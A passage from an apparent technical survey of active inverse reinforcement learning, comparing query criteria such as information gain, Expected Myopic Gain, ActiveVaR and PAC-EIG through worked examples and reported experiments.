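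The estimator in the 2024 paper uses the same sampled rewards in both places, which saves computation but introduces an error in the other direction. The average in step 4 includes the reward that generated the trajectory, and the trajectory is usually more likely under that reward than under the others. This makes the average too high, which lowers the score. No trajectory can have a log ratio above log₂ N, so with the paper's 20 sampled rewards the estimate can't exceed 4.3 bits, even if the true value is higher.

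Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, remove this downward error by leaving the generating sample out of the average. The learner only needs to rank the questions correctly, and they found that the two errors affect a ranking differently. The remaining upward error usually grows with the true score, which widens the gaps between good and bad options, while the downward error from reused samples usually narrows them. Their method is for engineering simulations that need a lot of computation, but the estimator has the same structure as the one for IRL.

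### Simulating more where the score may be highest

The basic estimate uses the same number of simulated trajectories for every starting state, even clearly poor choices. Bajgar and colleagues proposed a more selective method in 2024. They treat each log ratio as a noisy measurement of the state's true score and keep a running estimate μ of that score, with standard deviation σ. After simulating a fixed number of trajectories from every state, the learner simulates the next one from the state with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + 3σ. It then updates μ and σ for that state and repeats until its simulation budget runs out.

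Suppose one state has an estimated score of 0.40 with σ = 0.02, and another has 0.30 with σ = 0.10. Their upper bounds are 0.46 and 0.60, so the learner simulates from the second state, which might still turn out to be better. If further simulations bring its estimate to 0.31 with σ = 0.02, its bound falls to 0.37, and the learner goes back to the first state. A state whose upper bound is low from the start gets no further simulations.

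### The 7×7 experiment

Bajgar and colleagues tested both estimators on their 7×7 grids of independent random rewards. Each square had a 10% chance of ending the episode, and the tenth of squares with the highest rewards also ended it. The simulated demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The learner started with one trajectory from the top left corner and then chose a starting square for each new trajectory. To score a square by the basic method, it sampled 20 rewards and simulated two trajectories of at most 10 steps for each. The researchers ran every method on 16 random grids.

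They compared information gain with random querying, the entropy of the action values, and the predicted-action entropy of Kweon, Hwang and Park. They also tested versions of information gain that asked for single actions. They measured the entropy of the final reward posterior and the expected return of the learner's policy, meaning the average discounted reward it collects. Information gain over trajectories did better on both measures than random querying and the two entropy criteria.

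With equal simulation budgets, the selective method led to lower posterior entropy than the basic one, which needed about twice the budget to match it. At the same budget, the selective method was slightly slower, taking 6.6 seconds of scoring per question against 6.2, but this hardly mattered because sampling the posterior took about 20 seconds with either method. The selective method should have a greater advantage on larger grids, because the basic estimate needs more computation as the number of squares grows.

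The conditions favoured information gain, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the learner's own prior and the demonstrator behaved exactly as the learner assumed. The experiment shows that the criterion works when the learner's model is right, but not how well it works with a wrong β or a person who answers inconsistently.

### Information that changes no decision

The main objection to Reward-EIG is that the learner may ask about parts of the reward that don't affect what it does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person and can ask for a rating of each item. The robot has time for only four moves, and two routes could be best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn can affect the choice.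 A learner trying to identify the whole reward asks about all four items, although asking about those two would be enough. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) raises the same concern for learners that ask people to compare two behaviours.

Information gain also doesn't measure how much the learner could lose by choosing wrongly. In the four-state example, the learner's current choice has the same expected loss in Split (a 40% chance of losing 2) as in Hazard (a 10% chance of losing 8), yet Split's score is almost three times Hazard's. If reward C made action 1 in Hazard worse by 80 instead of 8, Hazard's score would still be 0.17 bits, because the demonstrator already avoids action 1 almost every time under C.

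Measuring information about the best decision instead of the whole reward does not solve this. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the question that gives the most information about the best decision can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available question's value. In its construction, the learner must guess two hidden bits and can look at one of them. Suppose the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.01, while the second is 1 with probability 0.1 and the penalty is 1. Looking at the first gives 1 bit of information and reduces the expected penalty by 0.005. Looking at the second gives only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected penalty by 0.1, 20 times as much.

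The objection is weaker for demonstrations than for ratings, because a demonstrated action is itself a decision. In the state where action 1 is worth 5 or 7 and action 2 is worth 1, a person who stated the value of action 1 would provide a full bit, but an action query with β = 1 provides only about 0.005 bits. Reward-EIG therefore gives such irrelevant questions a low score, as it does in Margin, and the learner will usually ask about uncertain choices first.

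Reward-EIG does not similarly discount choices in places the learner will never visit. Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 experiments fit this explanation. On 8×8 grids where an episode could start anywhere, Reward-EIG did about as well as information gain about regret, both at learning the reward and reducing regret. On 10×10 grids with only two starting squares, it did worse than a version of the regret criterion that gives more weight to states the learner's policy is likely to visit. Without that weighting, the regret criterion did no better than Reward-EIG.

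### When the reward itself matters

A fact about the reward that doesn't affect the learner's decisions now may affect them later, if the learner must use the reward under different dynamics. Villin and colleagues study this case with a non-Bayesian form of information gain. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each available set of dynamics, they measure how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to changes in the weights. The learner then requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would reveal most about the combinations of weights it knows least about.

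They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with the same unknown goal rewards, and measured regret in the maze where the learned reward worked worst. A learner that always chose the most informative maze reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. This advantage depends on having dynamics that reveal different information about the reward. In a separate test where all the available dynamics revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference.

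The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The demonstrator moved at random there, but its behaviour was still informative. If some ordinary squares had been more rewarding than others, the demonstrator would have favoured them, so its random movement showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. This differs from the jail, where the demonstrator would act at random whatever the reward was.

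All these methods average over the answers that the learner expects. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead defines a worst-case information gain and uses it to rank sources of feedback by how much they are guaranteed to reduce ambiguity about the reward. These sources can include demonstrations in different environments or from demonstrators with different kinds of behaviour.

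*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for gaps in the demonstrations without computing information gain. If people care about a feature and have demonstrated it well, it should vary little across demonstrations. The robot therefore treats features that vary widely as poorly specified, says in plain language which ones it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with people and a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random queries or passive data collection.

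## Asking for the largest expected improvement in the policy

A learner that only needs a good policy can score each question by how much the answer is expected to increase the policy's value, rather than by how much information it is expected to provide. Decision theorists call this expected gain the expected value of information. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) used it to choose questions about rewards and transition probabilities. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) extended the method to action queries. The criterion is "myopic" because it accounts for only one question ahead.

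### The gain from one answer

To score a question about state s, the learner goes through every answer a that the demonstrator might give:

1. It updates the reward posterior as if the demonstrator had already answered a.
2. It finds the best policy for the updated posterior.
3. It computes the values of the new policy and the old one, both under the updated posterior, and takes the difference.
4. It multiplies the difference by the predicted probability of the answer, p(a | s), and adds up the results.

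In symbols, with both values in the first line computed under the updated posterior:

Gain(s, a) = V(new policy) − V(old policy)

EMG(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) Gain(s, a)

The learner measures these values from its current state, or averages them over the states where it might start.

Step 3 evaluates both policies under the updated posterior because an answer can lower the learner's expectations and still improve its policy. Suppose the learner expects its usual route to be worth 10, but an answer reveals that it is worth only 2, so the learner switches to another route worth 5. The learner now expects 5 less than it did before the answer, but 3 more than if it had kept to its usual route. The gain under the updated posterior is never negative, because the new policy is the best one for that posterior.

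*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) shows that the two ways of measuring improvement give the same result when averaged over answers. The current policy's value rises after some answers and falls after others, but its average equals its value before the question. The score is therefore the average value of the new policy minus the present value of the current one.

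### Planning with the mean reward

Step 2 requires finding the best policy under a distribution of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this is the best policy for the mean reward, so each imagined answer means solving only one ordinary planning problem.

This works because the learner is uncertain only about the reward. Suppose it were also uncertain about the dynamics, and that one state gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, with γ = 0.9. The state is worth 1 if the learner always leaves after one step, and 10 if it stays forever. If these cases are equally likely, the average value is 5.5, but planning with the average probability of staying, 0.5, would give a value of only 1.8.

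The learner must also average the rewards themselves, not the parameters that describe them. For example, if the goal could be at either end of a corridor, averaging its position would place it in the middle, where it isn't under any candidate reward.

The computation is still heavy. On a grid of 441 squares with four actions, the learner must solve 441 × 4 = 1,764 planning problems before each question. It can solve the MDP once for every candidate reward and store the results, but the mean reward after an answer is a new mixture of those candidates, for which it usually has no stored solution.

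Bajgar and colleagues call directly minimising expected regret intractable, even when looking only one question ahead. In their setting, each answer is a whole trajectory, and each imagined trajectory requires running Bayesian IRL and planning again. Cohn, Durfee and Singh avoided the repeated inference by using a finite list of candidate rewards, so they only had to reweight the list to update the posterior.

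### Scores in the four-state example

Suppose the learner is equally likely to meet each of the four states. It currently chooses action 1 in Margin, Split and Hazard. The table shows which answers would change a choice, with each gain averaged over the four states.

| Question about | Answer | Probability | Choice that changes | Gain | Score of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | action 1 | 0.576 | Hazard, to action 2 | 0.09 | **0.19** |
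| Split | action 2 | 0.424 | Split, to action 2 | 0.33 | |
| Hazard | action 1 | 0.658 | none | 0 | 0.14 |
| Hazard | action 2 | 0.342 | Hazard, to action 2 | 0.41 | |
| Margin | either | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | either | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

As shown earlier, the answer "action 1" in Split makes the learner switch to action 2 in Hazard. The probability of C is then 0.153, so the mean advantage of action 1 in Hazard is 1 − 9 × 0.153 = −0.38, and the switch gains 0.38 in one state out of four. More than a quarter of Split's score comes from this effect on Hazard. A criterion based only on the learner's choice in the queried state would leave this out.

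The score also reflects the size of a possible loss, which affects information gain much less. If all the advantages in Hazard were ten times larger (+10, +10 and −80), the expected gain from asking there would rise from 0.14 to 2.0. The information gain would rise only from 0.17 to 0.47 bits, because the learner's total uncertainty about whether C is the true reward is 0.47 bits. If the learner would never encounter Hazard, asking about it would have an expected gain of 0, since neither answer would change a choice anywhere else.

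### Optimal for one question only

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues proved that the criterion picks the best possible question when the learner asks exactly one question before it acts and then keeps to the policy it chooses after the answer. The proof follows almost directly from the definition, because the score is exactly what the learner would gain under those conditions.

When the learner can ask more than once, the score leaves out the value of preparing for a later question. In Margin, a single answer never changes a choice, so the score is 0. However, if the learner asks there twice and the demonstrator takes action 1 both times, the probability of B rises to 0.51 and the learner switches to action 2 in Split. Together, the two questions are worth about 0.009. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), which concerns choosing which products to ask a customer to rate, describes the same failure,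 in which two questions may change the predictions dramatically as a pair although neither has any effect alone.

To find the best sequence of questions, the learner would have to plan a next question for every possible sequence of answers. In the 441-square grid, there are 1,764 combinations of a question and an answer, about 3 million sequences of two, and more than 10¹⁶ sequences of five. The order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior, but ignoring it still leaves more than 10¹⁴ cases. *Design for an Optimal Probe* (Duff, 2003) shows that when a learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the number of combined states of the world and the learner's knowledge also grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

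One-step scoring is also the usual shortcut in other fields that choose tests or observations. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) instead uses the statistical properties of large samples to estimate the value of many observations.

Repeating the one-step choice can still work well, because the learner picks each question after seeing the previous answer. In the four-state example, the best pair of questions fixed in advance is one about Split and one about Hazard, which together are worth 0.28. A learner that applies the criterion twice asks about Split first, then about Hazard if the answer was action 1, or about Split again if it was action 2. This strategy is worth 0.29, while complete knowledge of the reward would be worth 0.40.

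Cohn, Maxim and colleagues found something similar in two small environments, a seven-state tree and a nine-state grid. Over repeated sets of 10,000 randomly drawn problems, they compared two questions chosen one at a time with the fixed pair that did best on the same problems. The one-step method did better in two of the four comparisons and nearly as well in the others. When the questions were about rewards in the grid, for instance, its average gain was 2.31, against 2.13 for the best fixed pair and 1.60 for random questions. All the questions were about rewards or transition probabilities, and the simulated operator always answered correctly, so they gave much more direct information than action queries do.

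### The puddle world

Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared the criterion with binned policy entropy and random querying for choosing action queries, using a 21×21 version of the puddle world from the 2009 paper. The reward spreads out from two centres, each in one of 25 positions and either attractive or repellent, which gives 25 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 2,500 candidate rewards. The simulated demonstrator always took an optimal action. The learner asked up to five questions, and the researchers measured its regret from a fixed starting square.

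They varied the discount rate because it determines how much distant rewards matter. A reward ten steps away keeps almost none of its value at γ = 0.2, about 35% at 0.9, 90% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.999.

| Discount rate | Result over five questions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected Myopic Gain had lower regret throughout; entropy did about as well as random querying |
| 0.9 | Expected Myopic Gain did better than entropy on questions 2 to 4 |
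| 0.99 | The difference was smaller, and entropy did better on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | Expected Myopic Gain did better again |

At the lowest discount rate, only the squares near the start matter, and Expected Myopic Gain concentrated its questions there. Binned policy entropy does not depend on where the learner starts, so it led to questions about decisions that hardly affected the result. At a discount rate of 0.999, the learner collects most of its value by staying near a goal for a very long time, and the penalty for briefly touching a puddle on the way is negligible. Expected Myopic Gain therefore led the learner to map the area around the goal, while entropy did not favor the goal over the puddle.

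The researchers had expected the advantage to keep shrinking as the discount rate approached 1, so the result at 0.999 surprised them. They attribute the result at 0.99 to a balance in which neither the start nor the goal dominates. Each question may have been the best single choice at the time, but the questions chosen by entropy were better as a set. This is consistent with the limits of one-step scoring, although the researchers did not compare either method with an optimal sequence.

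### Driving with limited computing time

The second test used a simulated motorway, where the learner steered a car left, right or straight ahead among cars travelling at different constant speeds. Its reward depended on whether it was colliding, tailgating, trailing another car or driving on the shoulder. The learner knew the penalty for the shoulder and had to find the other three weights among 1,000 possible combinations. It asked all its questions before driving and assumed the demonstrator was very reliable (β = 40).

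Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the learner could not score every situation. It drew situations at random and scored as many as time allowed. Scoring a situation by entropy was about 200 times faster than scoring it by expected improvement, because it doesn't require a new plan for each possible answer. A learner that uses entropy can therefore choose from a much larger set in the same time.

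When the learner asked one question, entropy did better than Expected Myopic Gain with very little computing time. Extra time improved the choices made with Expected Myopic Gain but not those made with entropy, and Expected Myopic Gain overtook entropy once about 3 seconds were available. The learner had quickly found the question that entropy ranked highest, but another question would have improved the policy more.

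Cohn, Durfee and Singh then combined the two methods in a hybrid that draws 16 random questions, ranks them by entropy, and computes their expected gains in that order until time runs out. The hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

They also tested sequences of up to seven questions, with about 2 seconds to choose each one. In that time, the learner could score 400 situations by entropy or two by Expected Myopic Gain. Entropy did better than Expected Myopic Gain, but the hybrid did better than both. It used entropy to pick the best two of 16 situations and Expected Myopic Gain to choose between them. The entropy step added only about 4% to the computing time. With twice as much time, Expected Myopic Gain could score four situations per question and did best overall, although the hybrid was still ahead for the first two questions.

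The four-state example suggests why the filter worked. Cohn, Durfee and Singh computed the entropy from each candidate's optimal policy. This gives Split 0.97 bits, Hazard 0.47, and Margin and Tie 0, which is the same order as their expected gains. If the entropy is instead computed from a noisy demonstrator's probabilities, with ten bins, Margin ranks first, and a filter that kept only one question would keep Margin, which is worthless.

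Cohn later gave entropy some theoretical support by proving an upper limit on the learner's expected regret that falls to zero as the learner becomes certain of the best action. But the limit is loose because it is proportional to the number of candidate rewards. With 2,500 candidates, it is not useful until the entropy is below about 0.0004 in every state.

### Whether to ask at all

Expected gain is in the same units as reward, so the learner can compare it with the cost of a person's time. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues let the learner ask only when the expected gain exceeds that cost. The gain usually shrinks with each question, so the learner eventually stops asking. One-step scoring can make it stop too early, though, because it scores each question on its own. This would happen if the only useful questions left were pairs about Margin.

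The learner may also do better by waiting to ask. In the nine-state grid, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues had it postpone its one question until some possible answer would change its next action. This raised the average gain from 0.72 to 0.87 for questions about transition probabilities, because by then it was clear which dangerous square the learner had ended up near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards, which were already useful before the learner set off.

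*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses the same kind of score to decide when a robot should ask for help, and identifies two errors in the score that may partly cancel. The calculation assumes that the robot will ask nothing more during its current run, so it underestimates how well the robot will do. It also values each action as if the robot would know afterwards which task it was performing, which leads to an overestimate.

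*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to assistants based on language models. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, simulates answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that chose questions by information gain. In a separate question-answering task, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often answered straight away because it would learn as much from a correction as from a reply to a question.

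## Asking where the policy could fail badly

Expected improvement is an average over the reward posterior, so a likely small mistake can outweigh an unlikely serious one. In the four-state example, it is higher for a question about Split, where a wrong choice loses 2, than for one about Hazard, where a wrong choice loses 8. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) proposed a criterion called ActiveVaR that puts the serious mistake first. It is named after value-at-risk, a measure banks use for financial losses. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that a loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%.

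### How ActiveVaR chooses a state

The learner repeats the following steps:

1. It samples reward functions from the reward posterior.
2. It finds the most probable reward and computes the optimal policy for it. This is the learner's policy π.
3. For every state s where it might start, and every sampled reward R, it computes the regret of following π from there.
4. It takes a high quantile of the regrets in each state, usually the 95% level.
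5. It asks for the demonstrator's action in the state with the highest quantile, and adds the answer to the data.
6. It stops once the highest quantile is below a threshold ε.

The regret in step 3 covers everything that happens after the learner starts in s, not just the first action.

These scores take much less computation than Expected Myopic Gain because the learner doesn't have to simulate the demonstrator's answers. Sampling the posterior already involves solving the MDP for each reward, so the learner only has to evaluate one policy under each sampled reward. A state like the jail scores 0 because no action there is better than any other.

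Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid of squares in four colours, where each colour has an unknown reward. After one demonstration, ActiveVaR and binned policy entropy both select the same corner square. Entropy then selects another square next to a blue one. Every route from that side crosses blue, so learning blue's reward would not help the learner choose between them. ActiveVaR instead selects a square next to a yellow one.

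### Scores in the four-state example

Reward A is the most probable, and its optimal policy takes action 1 in Margin, Split and Hazard, so the learner makes the same choices as before.

| State | Regret under A, B, C | 95% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0, 0, 8 | **8** |
| Split | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| Margin | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Tie | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In Hazard, the regret is 0 with probability 0.9. This is below 0.95, so the 95% value-at-risk is 8 and the learner asks there first. Information gain and expected improvement both rank Split first.

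The ranking depends on the chosen level. At 90%, Hazard scores 0 and the learner asks about Split.

Planning with the most probable reward also affects where the learner asks next. If the demonstrator takes action 1 in Hazard, C becomes extremely unlikely and the learner moves on to Split. If the demonstrator takes action 2, the probability of C rises to 0.29, but A is still the most probable reward at 0.39. The learner therefore keeps choosing action 1 in Hazard, despite a 29% chance of losing 8, and asks there again. A learner that planned with the mean reward would switch to action 2 immediately. Brown and colleagues note that their approach works with any policy learned from demonstrations, so a designer could use the mean-reward policy instead.

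### Allowing for sampling error

The learner estimates each quantile from a limited number of sampled rewards, and by chance the estimate may be too low. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out a correction. They sort the N sampled regrets from lowest to highest. For the quantile level α, they use the regret at position k instead of the one at position Nα:

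k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Each sample falls below the true quantile with probability α, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution, which the formula approximates with a normal distribution. With α = 0.95, the learner takes the 961st smallest regret out of 1,000 samples instead of the 950th, and the 99th out of 100 instead of the 95th.

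The formula contains two percentages. The level α concerns uncertainty about the true reward, which only more answers can reduce, while the confidence level concerns sampling error, which the learner can reduce by computing for longer. The calculation also assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling method produces each reward by modifying the previous one. Brown and Niekum (2017) therefore kept only every 20th of 10,000 samples in a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*.

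A bound on regret also needs a fixed scale, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing the best policy. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features and requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

In tests on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain, the 95% bound was at or above the true regret about 98% of the time. It averaged 0.94 after a single demonstration. An older bound, based on how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, averaged 143 after one demonstration and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

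In a driving simulator, the bound correctly ranked three ready-made policies after one demonstration of safe driving. It was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one that stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that stayed on the road and tried to hit other cars. A bound that assumed the worst possible reward ranked the safe policy last, because that policy's use of the lanes differed most from the demonstrator's.

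The bound fails if the learner assumes the demonstrator is more reliable than they are. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bound was highly accurate with an assumed β of up to 10, but with β = 50 it often fell below the true regret. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. A learner that assumes too high a β could stop asking while its policy is still poor.

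### Deciding when to stop

Brown and Niekum's companion paper defines "demonstration sufficiency" as the point where the bound on regret falls below a chosen safety margin. In its small example, the learner receives one demonstration from each of a grid's three starting squares in turn. The value-at-risk bounds are all below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, because the third could not add any information about the reward. The bound that assumes the worst possible reward stays high until the learner has seen all three.

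The threshold ε is in units of reward, which may mean little to the person setting it. Brown, Cui and Niekum therefore suggest dividing the regret in each state by that state's optimal value. If the 95% value-at-risk is then 5%, the policy's return is within 5% of the best possible return with 95% confidence.

This percentage is misleading when values are negative, as they can be in a task with mostly penalties. Suppose the best policy has a value of −10 and the learner's policy has a value of −20. The regret is 10, and dividing it by −10 gives −100%, which is below any positive threshold. The learner would stop even though its policy's value is twice as negative as the best policy's.

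Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the learner's policy with one that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V(optimal) − V(learner)) / (V(optimal) − V(random))

If the random policy has a value of −60 in the same task, the normalised regret is 10/50, or 20%. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change this percentage, and neither does adding a constant to each reward in a task that never ends. Trinh and colleagues also replace the normal approximation in the confidence bound with an exact binomial calculation.

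The researchers compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. One stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations. The other set some demonstrations aside and stopped when the policy matched them all. In four simulated environments, the researchers scored each rule on whether it stopped too early or continued after the policy was good enough.

In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to the maximum and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that set some demonstrations aside. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same just because several demonstrations in a row contain similar information.

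Trinh and colleagues then let the learner use value-at-risk to choose the states in the grid and driving tasks. This reduced the share of states that needed a demonstration by about 13% compared with choosing states at random, without making the stopping decision less accurate.

They also tested the rule with 11 people, who chose their own demonstrations. With a threshold of 30%, the regret rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states and 25% of the driving task's. The other rules needed 45% to 69%. Participants gave the resulting policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal.

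The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these participants than from the simulated demonstrator, which showed states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples. If so, letting people choose what to show may reduce the number of demonstrations more than letting the learner choose what to ask, although the study did not compare the two directly.

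### Experiments with ActiveVaR

Brown, Cui and Niekum first tested action queries on 8×8 grids with 48 random features, so the learner had many unknown weights. ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than binned policy entropy or random querying.

Another experiment on similar grids used critique queries, in which the learner shows a run of behaviour and the demonstrator marks the good and bad parts. ActiveVaR started each eight-step run in the state with the highest value-at-risk. It was compared mainly with ARC, an earlier method by Cui and Niekum that chose runs by information gain. ARC learned more per query but took 866 seconds to choose each one, against 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. Random selection took 0.0015 seconds, which suggests that the timings leave out the sampling of the posterior. If so, the relative difference in the demonstrator's waiting time would be smaller than these figures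 imply.

ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random querying in the critique test. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the many features and rewards in the grid, which made almost any run informative. They then built a barrier world with few features and rewards, where a random question was less likely to be useful. There, random querying needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret from any starting state below 0.01. They designed this world to show when careful questions matter, so 3.45 is not an estimate of the typical benefit.

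The highway test used a three-lane simulator in which the learner's car moved twice as fast as the other two cars. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves with a keyboard, driving safely and staying on the road. As they gave more demonstrations, ActiveVaR selected rarer situations that the earlier driving had not covered. The test had no known true reward, so it shows what the learner would ask about but does not measure how much the answers would help.

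The last task was setting a table. A person who places a vase in the middle of a table might want it in the centre, or above a cup, or might not mind where it goes. The learner represented these preferences as attraction to or repulsion from each object and nine fixed points on the table. To choose a question, it generated 50 layouts by moving one object at a time. For each layout, it measured the distance between the position it would choose and the best position under each sampled reward. It asked for a demonstration in the layout where the 95th percentile of these distances was largest.

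In one version, the learner had to put a vase in the centre of a table without placing it on any of four other objects. In the other, it had to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. Over 100 trials of each, ActiveVaR led to smaller placement errors than random layouts. The value-at-risk also stayed above the largest actual error and got closer to it with more demonstrations. Because the loss is a distance, a user could set the stopping threshold in centimetres. A computer generated all the demonstrations from known preferences, and the researchers then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

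*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares ActiveVaR with a much stronger benchmark, a teacher that knows the best policy and selects a nearly optimal set of demonstrations. The test used 100 random 10×10 grids and a demonstrator that always answered with an optimal trajectory. The active methods performed similarly at first. Later, entropy did no better than random querying, while ActiveVaR and information gain continued to do better. ActiveVaR came close to the teacher, which suggests that choosing better questions would have helped little in these grids.

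### Losses beyond the quantile

A high quantile can reveal a problem that the average doesn't show. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) applies value-at-risk to policies for Atari games. In Breakout, a policy that never released the ball had a high average return under the reward posterior but a low return at the 5th percentile. Such a policy can get a high average return if the learned reward gives a small bonus for each moment the game continues.

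The quantile, however, does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If reward C had a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.1, Hazard's 95% value-at-risk would be 0, whether the possible loss was 8 or 8,000. The learner would not ask about Hazard, and the stopping rule would treat it as safe.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) raises this problem for tasks with rare but catastrophic outcomes. It also notes that value-at-risk is not "coherent", which means, among other things, that two risks combined can score higher than the sum of their separate scores. For example, two independent dangers that each have a 4% chance of occurring both score 0 at the 95% level. The chance that at least one occurs is 7.8%, so together they score above 0.

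They prefer conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If C has a probability of 0.04, Hazard would score 6.4 for a loss of 8, and 6,400 for a loss of 8,000. Their method uses this measure to choose a policy, not a question, and lets the user decide how much average performance to give up for safety. Finding the policy with the best value-at-risk is NP-hard, while their optimisation problem is a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. ActiveVaR avoids the hard problem because it only measures the risk of a policy that the learner already has. A designer could replace the quantile in ActiveVaR with conditional value-at-risk, since the learner can compute both from the same sampled regrets.

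### Risk that comes from a later choice

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection. ActiveVaR measures all the regret that follows from a starting state, but an action query covers only the first action, and the risk may come from a later one.

Their example has two states. In the first, one action has a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action has a reward of 10 and the other −10, and either action ends the episode. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state, and all combinations are equally likely. The discount rate is 0.9.

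If the learner starts in the first state and chooses wrongly both times, it loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. If it starts in the second, it can lose at most 20. Each loss has a probability of at least a quarter, so these are the 90% quantiles that the example uses. Bajgar and colleagues instead give the average regrets, 11 and 10, but the first state has the higher score either way. ActiveVaR therefore selects the first state, even though the choice there matters much less.

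If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5. The example assumes that an answer reveals the better action. Asking about the first state then reduces the expected regret to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1. (The paper gives the starting regret as 6 + 10γ, but its own terms add up to 6 + 5γ, which is 10.5 when γ = 0.9.)

The mistake wastes only one question here. Once the learner knows the better action in the first state, the worst regret from there falls to 18, below the 20 in the second state, so the learner asks about the second state next. But in a longer chain, it might ask about several minor choices before the important one. The problem also depends on asking for single actions, since a whole trajectory from the first state would show both choices.

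Bajgar and colleagues suggest measuring immediate regret instead, which counts only the loss from the action in the queried state. The worst immediate regret is 4 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the learner would ask about the second. Despite their objection, they consider ActiveVaR "a strong option", and on their 8×8 grids it performed about as well as their own criteria. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues found that ActiveVaR also clearly beat random querying in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

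## Asking about the policy's possible mistakes

Immediate regret depends on the true reward, so the learner is usually uncertain about the regret and can choose questions to reduce that uncertainty. In a paper presented at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Bajgar and colleagues based a query criterion on this idea. The criterion, PAC-EIG, uses expected information gain to look for a PAC policy. It developed from two simpler criteria, whose problems explain most of its design.

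### From expected regret to information about regret

Choosing the question that leaves the lowest expected regret would mean repeating the inference for every imagined answer, which Bajgar and colleagues considered too slow. They instead adapted an approach from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. Some of these methods estimate how much the next measurement will reveal about the maximum, rather than how much it will improve on the best result so far. Similarly, the learner asks the question it expects to reveal most about the regret of its policy. It can use its current posterior to estimate how much each question would reveal.

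However, the learner can know its regret exactly and still not know which action is best. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and one of two risky actions returns +50 while the other returns −100. The learner doesn't know which is which and considers both possibilities equally likely. Each risky action therefore returns −25 on average, so a learner that plans with the mean reward takes the safe action. Its regret is 50 in either case. Since the regret is already known, a question about this state scores 0, even though one answer would almost certainly show which action returns +50.

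### Regret action by action

Measuring immediate regret instead of total regret doesn't solve this problem on its own, because the immediate regret in that state is also 50 in either order. Bajgar and colleagues therefore compare the learner's action with each alternative separately. If the learner's policy takes action π(s) in state s, its loss relative to action a is

L(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a; R) − Q(s, π(s); R))

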